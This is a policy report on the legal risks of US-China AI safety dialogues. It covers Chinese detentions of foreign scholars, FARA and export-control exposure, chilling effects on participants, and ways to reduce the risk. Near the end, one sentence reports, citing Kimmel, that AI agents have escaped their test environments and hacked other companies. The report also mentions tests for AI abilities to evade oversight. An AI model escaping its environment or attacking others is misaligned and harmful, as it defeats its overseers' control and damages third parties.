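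On 2 December, Chinese authorities told the wife of US scholar Min Zin that they had moved him to a criminal detention centre in Yunnan province. The transfer suggests that China will prosecute him, though the charges remain unknown, according to Ya Libnan's *China moves US scholar Min Zin to criminal detention facility* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington said that judicial authorities handle cases according to law and that "there is no such thing as so-called wrongful detention".

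In June the ministry said that Min Zin was under "criminal detention" (CNA, *China arrests US scholar of Myanmar on suspicion of spying*, 2026). His supporters believe he was under residential surveillance instead, and the timing supports them, because his wife heard about the transfer one day before the six-month limit on that measure. Similarly, China charged Chen on 1 May 2025, four days before his six months were up (Samson, *Boston seismologist’s family breaks silence after 2 years of secret detention*, 2026). If the authorities use all the time the rules still allow in Min Zin's case, his trial might not begin until 2028.

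President Trump has raised both cases with Xi Jinping, and an aide raised them again at the Shenzhen summit in November, but neither man has come home. Min Zin's wife wants Trump to press Xi in person at the G20 summit later this month.

An AI researcher would not necessarily be treated as Min Zin was. He wrote about a civil war on China's border in which Beijing has a large stake, and China announced his arrest when it was about to receive Myanmar's president. AI safety, by contrast, is a subject that Xi himself has asked China and the United States to discuss. But Min Zin's case shows that an invitation from a Chinese institution and a history of uneventful visits offer little protection. The university that invited him may not have known what state security was planning.

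### Other detained scholars and go-betweens

Chen's case is worrying for technical experts because of the work he did. He studied how to tell North Korean nuclear tests from earthquakes, with funding from the State Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory. An adviser to his family said that he had never held a security clearance, that he worked with Chinese academics and that the research used public Chinese data. AsiaOne reported that before his arrest he had visited relatives and lectured at two Chinese universities.

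People who work on AI agreements often compare them with nuclear arms control, and one of their main subjects is how to detect violations. A lab researcher who explains in Beijing how outsiders could tell whether a company is secretly training a large model is doing work similar to Chen's. The adviser suspects that Chinese officials want Chen's help in hiding nuclear tests. This is speculation, but if it is correct, expertise can put someone at risk even if they have obtained nothing secret. The lab researcher has that kind of expertise, but does not have Chen's government funding or work on a nuclear subject.

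The best-known case involving a think-tank employee is the detention of Michael Kovrig. A Canadian diplomat on leave, he worked for the International Crisis Group, a non-profit that studies conflicts, and regularly talked to Chinese experts and officials. Chinese officers detained him in Beijing on 10 December 2018, nine days after Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. He spent nearly six months in solitary confinement. By his account, the lights were always on and interrogators questioned him for six to nine hours a day.

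A court tried Kovrig in secret in March 2021 but did not announce a verdict. China released him that September, within hours of Meng's release in Canada. Beijing denied that it had taken him hostage, but few people outside China believed it. Nothing Kovrig did in a meeting could have removed the risk of being taken hostage, because that risk depended on a decision by Canadian police. There is no sign that China plans to retaliate for Jin's prosecution in the United States, but an American who expects to be in Beijing during her trial has reason to follow the case.

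Participants may also be at risk from what others do with information after a conversation. Michael Spavor, a Canadian businessman with contacts in North Korea, was detained by China on the same day as Kovrig. He later alleged that Kovrig had passed on what he told him to the Canadian government without Spavor's knowledge. Kovrig denied any involvement in espionage, and the Canadian government settled with Spavor in 2024. At the workshop, the professor might talk freely to the retired official as a fellow scholar and then learn from an interrogator that a summary had gone to Washington.

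Hideji Suzuki's case is the closest to a prosecution for asking a question. Suzuki ran a Japanese association for youth exchanges with China and had visited the country more than 200 times. Officers detained him in Beijing in July 2016 and, he says, kept him under residential surveillance for about seven months. A court sentenced him to six years in prison for espionage, and he returned to Japan in October 2022.

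According to Suzuki, the evidence included a meal in December 2013 with a Chinese diplomat he knew. Suzuki asked about Jang Song-thaek, the North Korean leader's uncle, whose fall from power was already in the news. The diplomat said he did not know. The court accepted that Suzuki was working for Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, which China considers a spy organisation, but he denies this. The trial was closed, so outsiders have only his account of the evidence. The alleged link to the agency probably mattered more than the question. Still, if his account is accurate, a question about current affairs became part of an espionage case even though it produced no information.

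Nobu Iwatani, a historian at Hokkaido University who had previously worked for a Japanese defence research institute, was luckier. He went to Beijing in September 2019 at the invitation of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Officers detained him and said they had found material containing state secrets in his hotel room. It was reportedly old books and documents about the Nationalist government of the 1930s and 1940s. China released him on bail after about two months, and its foreign ministry said he had confessed and shown repentance. Japan had raised the case at a high level while preparing for a state visit by Xi.

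Iwatani's case is a warning about printed material for anyone going to the AI workshop. Article 14 of the present law bars people from illegally obtaining or holding documents that officials have classified as state secrets. Even an old government handbook from a second-hand shop could be one of these, and a visitor usually can't check whether it is still classified.

### How rare these cases are

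There is no publicly known case of China detaining a foreigner, charging them or barring them from leaving because of an unofficial AI dialogue. Hass and Edelman's dialogue with Tsinghua has continued through a trade war, a pandemic and several diplomatic crises without any reported arrest.

Overall, China rarely detains foreigners for espionage. Chinese immigration officials counted about 65 million border crossings by foreigners in 2024, or roughly 32 million visits if nearly everyone who arrived also left. The Foley Foundation, which campaigns for hostages, told Reuters in July 2026 that China was unjustly holding at least 12 Americans, including people under exit bans. Japan has had more cases than most countries, with at least 17 of its citizens detained on suspicion of spying since 2014.

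By these numbers, the risk to the average traveller appears tiny, but most travellers are tourists and business people who never ask a ministry adviser about unpublished rules. No one can calculate the risk for foreign experts who attend policy meetings in China, because their number is not published. It must be higher than a tourist's but is probably still small. If there were several thousand such visits a year and one or two arrests, the risk would be above one in a thousand for some groups and far lower for others, depending on their subject, their former employers and where they were born.

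The count of known cases is also incomplete. Chen's family stayed silent for 20 months while diplomats tried to free him, so a list of detained American scientists would not have included him until July 2026. Families of people under exit bans have similar reasons to keep quiet. If state security questioned a visitor to an AI meeting for a day in a hotel room, the visitor might well never mention it.

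### When an organiser needs a Chinese partner

Before anyone travels, the convenor must also comply with China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since January 2017. The law requires foreign foundations, think tanks and other non-profits that carry out activities in mainland China either to register an office there or to file the details of each temporary activity with the police. The American non-profit has no office in China, so its workshop needs a filing.

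A foreign non-profit cannot make this filing by itself. It must find a Chinese partner, which has to be a government body, a public institution such as a state university, or a recognised social organisation. The co-host university qualifies, but the engineer's company does not. The process then works as follows:

1. The non-profit and the university sign a written agreement.
2. The university gets whatever approvals it needs for an event with foreigners.
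3. At least 15 days before the workshop, the university files the agreement with the local police, along with the event's purpose, place, dates and sources of funding.
4. The non-profit sends any money for the event through the university's bank account.

One filing can cover up to a year, so a series of meetings with the same partner may need only one. Chinese police have recorded thousands of temporary activities since 2017. Most foreign groups that hold a conference with an established university can expect the administrative process to be slow but not confrontational.

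The convenor cannot avoid the filing by paying the university to hold the workshop in the university's name, because the law also forbids unregistered groups to fund activities indirectly. The law probably does not cover a foreigner who only attends a Chinese university's own conference, but the hypothetical workshop is a joint event whose agenda the American non-profit wrote.

Under Article 53, separate rules cover exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, and between foreign and Chinese research institutions in natural science and engineering. Two universities could therefore hold a technical workshop on testing AI agents without this filing, while a policy think tank would need to file for a workshop with the same agenda. The law would not apply to an AI company as an organiser, because it is not a non-profit.

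The law also bans foreign non-profits from "political activities" but does not define the term. Organisers who end a workshop with a statement calling on Beijing to accept foreign test results are trying to change Chinese policy. Officials who welcome the AI dialogue are unlikely to object, and the university would probably have asked about the statement before agreeing to host. But if relations worsened, police could use the statement to claim that the event went beyond its declared purpose.

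Police can stop an unfiled event, confiscate money and equipment, and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to ten days. They can also punish the Chinese partner, so a partner university has a strong reason to insist on filing. More serious conduct, such as obtaining state secrets, can lead to expulsion for the foreigners involved and a ban on the organisation.

Two days after Kovrig's detention, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the International Crisis Group had not registered in China and that its staff would be breaking the law if they carried out activities there. The authorities never showed that this was why they arrested Kovrig, and prosecutors accused him of much graver crimes. The missing registration gave the government something to say publicly while it kept the espionage allegations secret.

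A proper filing with the police would remove that argument and show that the convenor hid nothing from them. But it would not bind the Ministry of State Security, which runs its own investigations and could still detain a participant.

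## How legal risk changes what is said and who attends

No one is publicly known to have been prosecuted in either country for something they said at an unofficial AI dialogue. If the laws change these talks, they do so mostly by making people cautious, so that some decline invitations and others attend but leave things out. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or activity for fear of legal consequences.

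No published survey appears to cover whether legal risk changes what participants in AI dialogues say or whether they attend. The closest evidence comes from surveys of scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and of foreign scholars who study China. Both groups report a lot of fear, but the surveys provide much less evidence about what people have stopped doing. Some Chinese researchers at private AI companies face a more direct obstacle, because they now need official permission to go abroad.

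### How a small risk can outweigh a real benefit

Someone deciding whether to attend can compare the value of the meeting with the expected loss, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. The example below applies this comparison to the retired official and the postdoc from the hypothetical Beijing workshop, using invented figures.

| | Retired official | Postdoc |
|---|---|---|
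| Value of attending | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Chance of serious legal trouble | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Loss if it happens | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Expected loss | $200 | $4,000 |
| Sensible decision | Attend | Stay away |

The retired official has a pension and would mainly face legal bills. The postdoc must obey the laws of both countries, could lose a career and the right to live in the United States, and could be prevented from leaving China after a visit home. Staying away is the sensible choice for the postdoc, even though there is a 99.8 per cent chance that nothing would happen.

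The postdoc cannot know whether the chance is 1 in 500. The expected loss would be $400 at 1 in 5,000, which would make the trip worthwhile, but $20,000 at 1 in 100. A lawyer could narrow that range if the rules were clear, but the authorities have wide discretion in interpreting terms such as "request" in FARA or "intelligence" in Chinese criminal law. People with a lot to lose will often plan for the worse end of the range.

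The postdoc could also attend and say less. If keeping quiet on technical questions cut the risk to 1 in 2,500, the expected loss would fall to $800, and the trip would be worth making even if the silence reduced its value to $1,500. The postdoc would still be on the attendance list, so counting participants cannot detect this kind of chilling effect.

The lab researcher has to get approval from a company lawyer, who has even less reason to take the risk. If the workshop goes well, the public benefits but the lawyer gets no credit, and if it goes badly, the lawyer can be blamed for approving the trip. Refusing is safe for the lawyer because nobody can identify an accident that the cancelled conversation would have prevented.

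Chinese employers are getting advice that could push them the same way. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, tell technology companies to include foreign travel in their export-control procedures, with written records and clear limits on what staff may share. They list AI developers among the staff who need particular attention and warn that even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. This is sensible legal advice, but each extra approval gives another person the chance to refuse a trip.

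### The China Initiative

The best-studied American example is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, write that it mostly targeted scientists of Chinese origin at US universities, typically for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions when applying for federal grants. By their count, the government openly investigated about 150 academics and charged two dozen.

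Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was arrested in January 2021. His laboratory then closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. His colleagues could see that an innocent person might lose a laboratory even if the charges were later dropped.

Most of the court cases ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*, and prosecutors dropped others before trial, as they did with Chen. But in December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying to investigators about his links with a Chinese university and recruitment programme. The department closed the Initiative in early 2022, citing "perceptions" that it unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin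 as disloyal.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities:

- 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 65 per cent were worried about collaborating with China.
- 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research.
- 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States.

Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the 445 people who intended to avoid grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66 per cent worried that working with Chinese researchers would draw suspicion. The fear of liability fits well with how the postdoc weighed the decision, since an honest error is always possible and the respondents had seen prosecutors treat omissions on forms as crimes.

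These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. The researchers ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's case, and surveyed people they could reach rather than a random sample. Frightened scientists had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the likely biases exaggerate the Initiative's harm, but note that two similar surveys had consistent results.

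The survey also measured intentions, which people don't always act on. To measure behaviour, the researchers used the institutional affiliations on 2.3 million scientific papers. The number of Chinese-origin scientists moving back to China each year had been rising for years before 2018. It rose faster afterwards in most fields, and by 2021 it was roughly five to six times its 2005–2010 level. This is consistent with the Initiative driving people away, but the Initiative can't be the whole explanation because the rise began before 2018.

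A 2021 survey by the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, and the University of Arizona drew responses from 1,949 scientists of both Chinese and non-Chinese descent, according to Diverse's *Study Finds Racial Profiling of Scientists of Chinese Descent*. About half of the scientists of Chinese descent feared surveillance by the US government, compared with 12 per cent of the others. Yet they were, if anything, keener to collaborate. The Committee of 100's *Racial Profiling Among Scientists* (2021) reports that 92 per cent of them wanted stronger research collaboration with China, compared with 82 per cent of the others.

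Neither survey asked about policy dialogues. A physicist might be even quicker to decline a workshop in Beijing than to give up a federal grant, because declining the workshop may not mean losing research money, but this is a guess. The surveys are also about five years old, and the Initiative they concern no longer exists under that name.

### Foreign scholars who study China

The main evidence on the Chinese side is a survey reported in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2019). In spring and summer 2018, Greitens and Truex emailed 1,967 social scientists who studied China and worked outside the mainland, mostly in North America and Western Europe. They received 562 complete responses, or about 29 per cent.

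Serious trouble was rare. About 9 per cent of the scholars said that Chinese authorities had questioned them in the previous ten years, known as being "invited to tea". About 5 per cent had had difficulty getting a visa, and 12 people believed that China had blacklisted or banned them. Inside Higher Ed reported that 14 people, or 2.5 per cent, had been temporarily detained or physically intimidated.

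Many more scholars had changed their behaviour. Nearly half had described a project differently while in China, 24 per cent had shifted a project towards something less sensitive, and 16 per cent had abandoned one. Two-thirds thought their research was sensitive, although the government had never directly signalled this to most of them. One respondent said that scholars learn where the boundary is only once they have crossed it.

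This is partly because warnings tend to reach people indirectly. More respondents said that someone had warned a colleague about their work (12 per cent) than said that anyone had warned them personally (9 per cent). A foreign researcher who hears of a warning through a colleague learns that the subject is dangerous and that a Chinese friend could suffer for it. Many respondents said they kept quiet to protect other people, and some did not regard this as self-censorship. At the Beijing workshop, the retired official might not ask about a draft rule because the professor would have to live with the consequences of answering.

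The survey also suggests that a milder penalty can silence someone more effectively than a harsh one. Greitens and Truex note that permanently blacklisted scholars may feel they have nothing left to lose and become openly critical. Someone whose visa is only delayed has a reason to stay careful. Regular participants in Track II talks are in a similar position, since their usefulness depends on getting the next visa.

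Universities offered little help in dealing with the Chinese government. In the survey, scholars most often answered "None" when asked what institutional support they had received.

Studying Chinese politics is different from testing AI models, and archive access, the most common problem in the survey, hardly matters to AI researchers. Greitens and Truex also could not say how much self-censorship came from fear of punishment rather than courtesy or research ethics. In *Researching China in Hard Times* (2024), Truex wrote that it was unclear whether the survey's figures still held after the pandemic and new security laws, and that scholars no longer knew where the boundaries were.

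Newer research has not replaced the 2018 figures, but it covers people inside China, whom that survey left out. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that Communist Party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from colleagues have led scholars in China to censor themselves. The professor at the workshop probably feels all of these pressures before any foreign guest arrives.

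### Reasons that have little to do with prosecution

People avoid contact with China for many reasons, and surveys tend to mix them together. When Xie and colleagues asked people why they did not feel safe, 67 per cent mentioned government investigations and 65 per cent mentioned anti-Asian hatred and violence. The survey took place during the pandemic, and 83 per cent of respondents said they had been insulted outside work in the previous year, so ending every investigation would not have made these people feel safe.

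Funding also influences researchers' choices. In the 2018 survey, 20 per cent of China scholars called political pressure from China a very important influence on their research, compared with 35 per cent for funding and 41 per cent for the demands of tenure and promotion. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* describes two randomised survey experiments on how scientists and officials judge research proposals, and concludes that geopolitical pressure affects their judgments as well as formal policy. A scientist who avoids Chinese partners for this reason is trying to protect a grant and may not have considered the risk of prison.

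The same problem affects evidence about Chinese researchers who leave the United States. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) attributes their departures to uncertain funding and closer scrutiny, but also to larger research budgets in China. Some American scientists stay silent for reasons unrelated to China. A 2026 survey described in Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* links their silence to federal science policy in general.

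Border questioning lies somewhere between inconvenience and legal danger. Mahboubi (2023), in *An American Legal Scholar Returns to China*, wrote that a few cases of intrusive questioning on arrival had a "significant and persistent chilling effect" because accounts of them spread by word of mouth, and that Chinese students and scholars entering the United States had recently fared worse. Questioning can deter people even when no one is charged, so court records do not capture this effect. For example, an engineer who has spent four hours in a side room at an American airport may decline the next invitation.

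Politics can also stop a meeting before participants consider the legal risks. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that China suspended several official dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Governments have less direct control over unofficial talks, but a Chinese university can easily cancel a meeting by saying that the room is no longer available.

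### Chinese AI researchers who need permission to travel

The clearest change in attendance rules has come from Beijing. In early 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but did not ban the trips outright. Officials were worried about data leaks, technology theft and foreign companies recruiting their best people, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

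By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some people. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says that certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, must get approval before any trip abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their travel plans. The authorities list people by their importance to the country, so a junior researcher with rare skills could be on the list while a senior manager is not. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the government has not published the list or the criteria.

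According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the approval requirement had been extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The report did not describe a total ban, and it was unclear how many families the rule covered. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarising the same report, added that Beijing planned to expand the list over time. This appears to be the position as of December 2026.

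A separate, public regulation took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have violated export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for a ban. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), officials must explain the decision in writing, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

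Song and Guan read the regulation narrowly. They say it requires an actual violation, that a person's job or employer is not enough, and that it creates no general exit-approval system. If they are right, the approval list must rest on some other law or on informal pressure on companies. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore was less reassured, saying in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the rules gave China a "wide remit" and that outsiders would learn how it used them only from actual cases.

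The published regulation can have a chilling effect, because an engineer who answers a technical question in Singapore now has to consider whether they will be able to travel again. The approval list, by contrast, takes away the choice of whether to take part from anyone who asks for permission and does not get it, even if they are willing to accept the risk.

None of these reports mentions AI safety dialogues, and officials could approve a trip to one while refusing a trip to a job interview in California. The engineer can still attend a workshop in Beijing without crossing a border. But if more meetings move to China for this reason, American participants will be more exposed to Chinese law.

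### Who is missing and who remains

Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, found that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. They thought this led to a narrow focus on geopolitics. They did not attribute the mix of participants to the law, and an obvious alternative explanation is that former diplomats tend to invite people they know. Still, legal risk would push attendance in the same direction.

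Staff at American AI laboratories have the unpublished knowledge that makes a technical discussion worthwhile, but export rules and trade-secret law protect that same knowledge. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, suggest that developers may be wary of letting employees attend in case they reveal what the company has achieved internally, but give no examples of a developer refusing.

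People with security clearances can usually attend lawfully if they follow the reporting rules. But a clearance is often a condition of employment, and someone who hopes for a government post in a few years may not want to list a dozen Chinese contacts on the application form, so it is easier to wait until retirement. Both former American officials who spoke to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, joined a Track II dialogue only after leaving government. Their timing is little evidence of fear, though, because Track II excludes serving officials by definition.

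Chinese citizens who work in American laboratories probably have the strongest reasons to decline invitations. In the 2018 survey, 35 per cent of Chinese citizens working abroad had moved a project towards a less sensitive subject, compared with 22 per cent of other scholars. Having relatives in China adds to the pressure. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 37 per cent of respondents cited possible retaliation by either government against their family, friends or collaborators as a reason for feeling unsafe.

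Americans of Chinese descent have a firmer right to stay in the United States than noncitizens, but many of them learned from the China Initiative that citizenship does not prevent suspicion. Talks would be worse without them, because someone who has worked in both languages can catch a misunderstanding over a word such as 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security", before it disrupts the discussion.

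Staff of Chinese organisations on the Entity List may not be invited, because their presence limits what the Americans can tell everyone else at the meeting. There is no public record of whether scientists at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, have been invited less often since the United States added it to the list.

If all these people become less likely to attend, the remaining participants will mostly be retired officials, think-tank researchers, and senior professors whose governments already know and tolerate what they do. Many of them are very good at these talks. A retired general, for example, can explain an idea informally to former colleagues, which the postdoc cannot do. But these participants may not know why a particular test fails, and the Chinese participants who can travel most easily are likely to be those whom officials trust to keep to approved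 positions.

The deterrent may also work poorly against the people it is meant for. Unlike an honest scientist, a visitor sent to Washington by an intelligence service has that service's help in leaving China and has already accepted the risk of arrest.

### Which subjects disappear

Participants are most likely to avoid discussing unpublished test results, safety incidents inside companies, the number of chips in a data centre, the design of chips that could verify an agreement, and what a government plans to do next. A useful answer on any of these subjects could get at least one participant into legal trouble. Published research and general principles are much safer, so a cautious group will tend to discuss those instead.

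Both sides consider some of the lost subjects promising. Kimmel polled 13 people about twelve possible topics for the two governments. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and the other six work on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. The topics with the highest combined scores for feasibility and value included AI-enabled chemical and biological weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from criminals and other non-state groups. The former officials also saw a reasonable chance of progress on using AI to fix flaws in open-source software.

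The sample was tiny and consisted mainly of Kimmel's professional contacts, and the poll did not cover legal risk. But diplomats can easily agree in general terms about both biological weapons and software flaws, while engineers could get into trouble under current or proposed export rules for discussing the details. Two delegations could therefore agree that a danger is serious but be unable to compare their tests for it.

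The law can discourage discussion of subjects that security specialists consider fairly safe. Guest and Williams looked for topics that were unlikely to help a rival build dangerous systems or to reveal a country's AI capabilities. Their list includes technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system evade oversight, the subject of the hypothetical workshop. But the lab researcher would probably need a licence to explain an unpublished test of this kind to the engineer.

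### Evidence that people still talk

The dialogues have continued despite the legal risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The Brookings series with Tsinghua is still running, and delegates to other dialogues put their names to public documents, which suggests that legal fear is not overwhelming.

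Participants have also described frank conversations. DefenseScoop published *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* in May 2024, just after a meeting on military AI. In it, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said the whole point of such a dialogue was open discussion that governments might not manage officially. Another participant, a former senior official who asked not to be named, recalled a Chinese official suggesting, perhaps as a joke, that a weapon needed only a "75% safety level". When the Americans objected, the Chinese official asked whether the result would be "one dead American".

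This group had found ways to discuss details without revealing secrets. It ran exercises about two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, in which an algorithm killed a pilot and neither side could prove it was an accident. The former official said this helped move the Chinese participants from broad principles to practical questions, such as how to investigate an accident involving an AI weapon. The official also assumed someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind because a report sent through intelligence channels would reach the Chinese government faster.

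Mahboubi had a similar experience on a three-week academic visit in the summer of 2023. Mahboubi had some worries beforehand but no trouble with officials, and old friends spoke as openly as ever. Mahboubi also noticed that many Chinese colleagues who used to test political limits had become more careful and turned to safer subjects. People may speak freely to a friend of thirty years and still avoid risky topics in their work, so both observations could easily be true.

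This evidence comes from people who attended, so it leaves out anyone who declined an invitation or never received one because a university was nervous about the legal risk. The former officials also had unusual protection because they met Pentagon staff before the Thailand dialogue and planned to do so again afterwards, which a graduate student could not arrange.

The laws are also meant to keep participants silent about some things. Guest and Williams point out that certain safety techniques make AI systems more useful as well as safer. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It can reduce harmful behaviour, but it also gives developers better control over a system that they might use for cyberattacks. Knowing how capable a rival's systems are could also help a country plan around them. Governments have good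 reasons to stop participants from giving away such information as a way to build trust.

Export controls work as intended if the lab researcher refuses to explain the design of an advanced chip in Beijing, but they discourage lawful speech if the researcher also refuses to discuss a published paper with the engineer. Silence about the unpublished test of an AI agent is harder to classify. It is probably the lawful choice when the engineer is listening, but Congress and the Commerce Department were worried about helping China's military and may never have considered a conversation about keeping AI under control. That conversation has become more urgent because, as Kimmel notes, AI agents have now escaped their test environments and hacked other companies.

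## What participants and governments can do to reduce the risk

The convenor of the hypothetical Beijing workshop could have avoided most of the FARA problem by sending the co-host university one email saying that the Americans would decide for themselves whether to promote the recommendations in Washington. Most other safeguards take more effort, since they involve asking officials for an answer, publishing work early or moving the meeting. Some also reduce the risk under one country's law but increase it under the other's.

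### Asking the Justice Department about FARA

People who plan to work with a foreign partner can ask the Justice Department in advance whether they would have to register. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a request costs $96 and must describe a real plan with named parties. The department aims to answer within 30 days of receiving all the information it needs.

Two answers from 2024 show that the Justice Department treats a guest at a foreign conference very differently from a co-host. The department's *Request for an Advisory Opinion Pursuant to 28 C.F.R. § 5.2* (2024), sent in August, concerned a journalist who had retired from government service. A foreign government was paying for the journalist's flights, hotels and meals at a conference in its own country. The department replied that the journalist did not have to register, provided that they returned from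 the trip "without obligation" to the host.

In an October letter with the same title, the Justice Department told an American non-profit that it did have to register. The non-profit planned a conference abroad with a foreign research institute, which would pay for the venue and food. The Americans would invite US policymakers and journalists and pay some of their travel costs, and the two groups would settle the agenda together. The non-profit said it was not acting at the institute's request. The department decided that the non-profit would still be an agent, because the contract obliged it to spend money in the United States for the institute's benefit. The department took more than five months to answer, and the non-profit sent three further letters in that time.

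The Beijing workshop is uncomfortably similar. It has a better claim to the academic exemption than a conference of politicians, but the joint statement weakens that claim. The convenor would be safer if the agreement with the university did not require the American non-profit to pay for anyone's flights.

A favourable reply from the Justice Department protects only the people who asked, and only while the facts they gave remain accurate. It covers FARA but not Section 951. The department keeps requests confidential, but the 2008 text of its *Administration and Enforcement of Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, as Amended* reserves the right to use them "for any governmental purpose". The office that answers is part of the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, whose prosecutors also handle spying and export cases. Someone who has been told to register can no longer claim to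 have been unaware of the duty.

Advisory opinions issued to others are free to read, but the Justice Department warns that they give readers no enforceable rights. They can also be hard to keep track of. In autumn 2025 the department posted 17 new opinions and then removed them, according to Inside Political Law's *DOJ Posts, Then Takes Down, Seventeen New Advisory Opinions* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach* describes a continued effort to narrow FARA's exemptions, so a convenor who requests an opinion now may well get an unfavorable one.

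### Written terms between the participants

The convenor could also ask everyone to sign a page stating that nobody is acting at anyone else's request. This addresses FARA and Section 951, and is easy to write. It does not help with the Logan Act, which applies even to people acting on their own initiative.

The Justice Department disregards such wording when the facts contradict it. *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits*, from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes a May 2023 case in which an American non-profit wanted to send retired officers to lecture a foreign government's officials and to lobby Congress to improve that country's security. The department accepted that the group was acting on its "own initiative" and did not require it to register.

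In December 2023 the department reached the opposite result about a non-profit that worked on atrocity crimes. The group had agreed in discussions to train officials and supply information to a foreign government, and the department treated this as agreeing to act under foreign control. Although no money would have changed hands and a planned memorandum would have let the group decide what information to give, the department's view was that the relationship required registration. The group's reports to US agencies also required registration, even though the foreign government had not directed them.

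The terms therefore help only if participants turn down actual requests. In another case, the Justice Department found that someone had become an agent by agreeing to a foreign politician's request to arrange meetings with members of Congress. If the professor emails the convenor to suggest a Senate briefing, the signed terms will not help much unless the convenor declines.

### Asking the Commerce Department about technology

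For technical material, the lab researcher can ask BIS for a classification, an advisory opinion or a licence. A classification identifies an item's control-list category, and BIS rules set a limit of 14 days for it. An advisory opinion answers a question about how the rules apply, and the limit is 30 days. A licence permits a particular transfer. BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* gives officials 90 days to resolve a licence application or refer it to the president.

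In practice a licence can take much longer. The average was 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed technology exporters in 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of the respondents, 56 per cent reported average waits of more than 180 days, and 33 per cent more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with bad experiences had more reason to reply, so the official 62-day average is probably a better guide to the typical case. But a licence to explain AI tests to a Chinese company would not be typical and could take longer.

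If the wait matched the 2025 average, the researcher could apply at the end of March for a workshop on 1 June 2027. To allow for a 300-day wait, the researcher would need to apply in early August 2026.

A licence also has to describe the technology in advance, so the researcher could apply to share a particular test program and a written explanation with the engineer, but not the answer to a question that nobody has asked yet. BIS refuses licences by default for many organisations on the Entity List, so the application might be wasted effort. A classification could confirm that the test code is in the least restricted category, but BIS does not allow anyone to cite it as proof that the code is subject to the regulations. It would not settle, for instance, whether the code counts as fundamental research. None of these documents replaces permission from the company that owns the code.

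### Publishing before the meeting

Publishing technical material before a meeting is the most dependable way to avoid violating US export rules. It would also help the engineer under China's draft AI controls, which exempt technology that is already public. If the lab researcher posts the test code and a description of how it works a month before the workshop, everyone can discuss them in detail.

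A company that publishes a test loses any advantage it had from keeping the test secret, and some tests are too dangerous to publish in full. Researchers can sometimes separate the method from the dangerous content, for example by publishing the program that scores a model's answers along with harmless sample questions. Each side could then run the test at home on its own models. The discussion afterwards is still risky because participants are likely to ask why a model failed, and the answer may not be in the published material.

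Retired officials should not rely on publication to reduce their legal risk, because those who signed secrecy agreements often have to submit writing about their old work to their former agency before publishing it.

### Official notice and approval

Telling the State Department about a workshop helps American participants defend against a Logan Act charge of acting without authority. It also gives them a record of openness if the FBI later asks about their Chinese contacts. But the department may object, and going ahead after an objection would look worse than never having told it.

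Reporting back afterwards is more delicate. If the retired official promises the department an account of what Chinese participants say, Chinese investigators could regard this as accepting a task from a foreign government, and could suspect the professor of supplying the information. A safer approach is to tell every participant in advance that the organisers will brief both governments, and then to give both governments the same written summary without naming speakers. Washington would learn less from this summary than from a private report.

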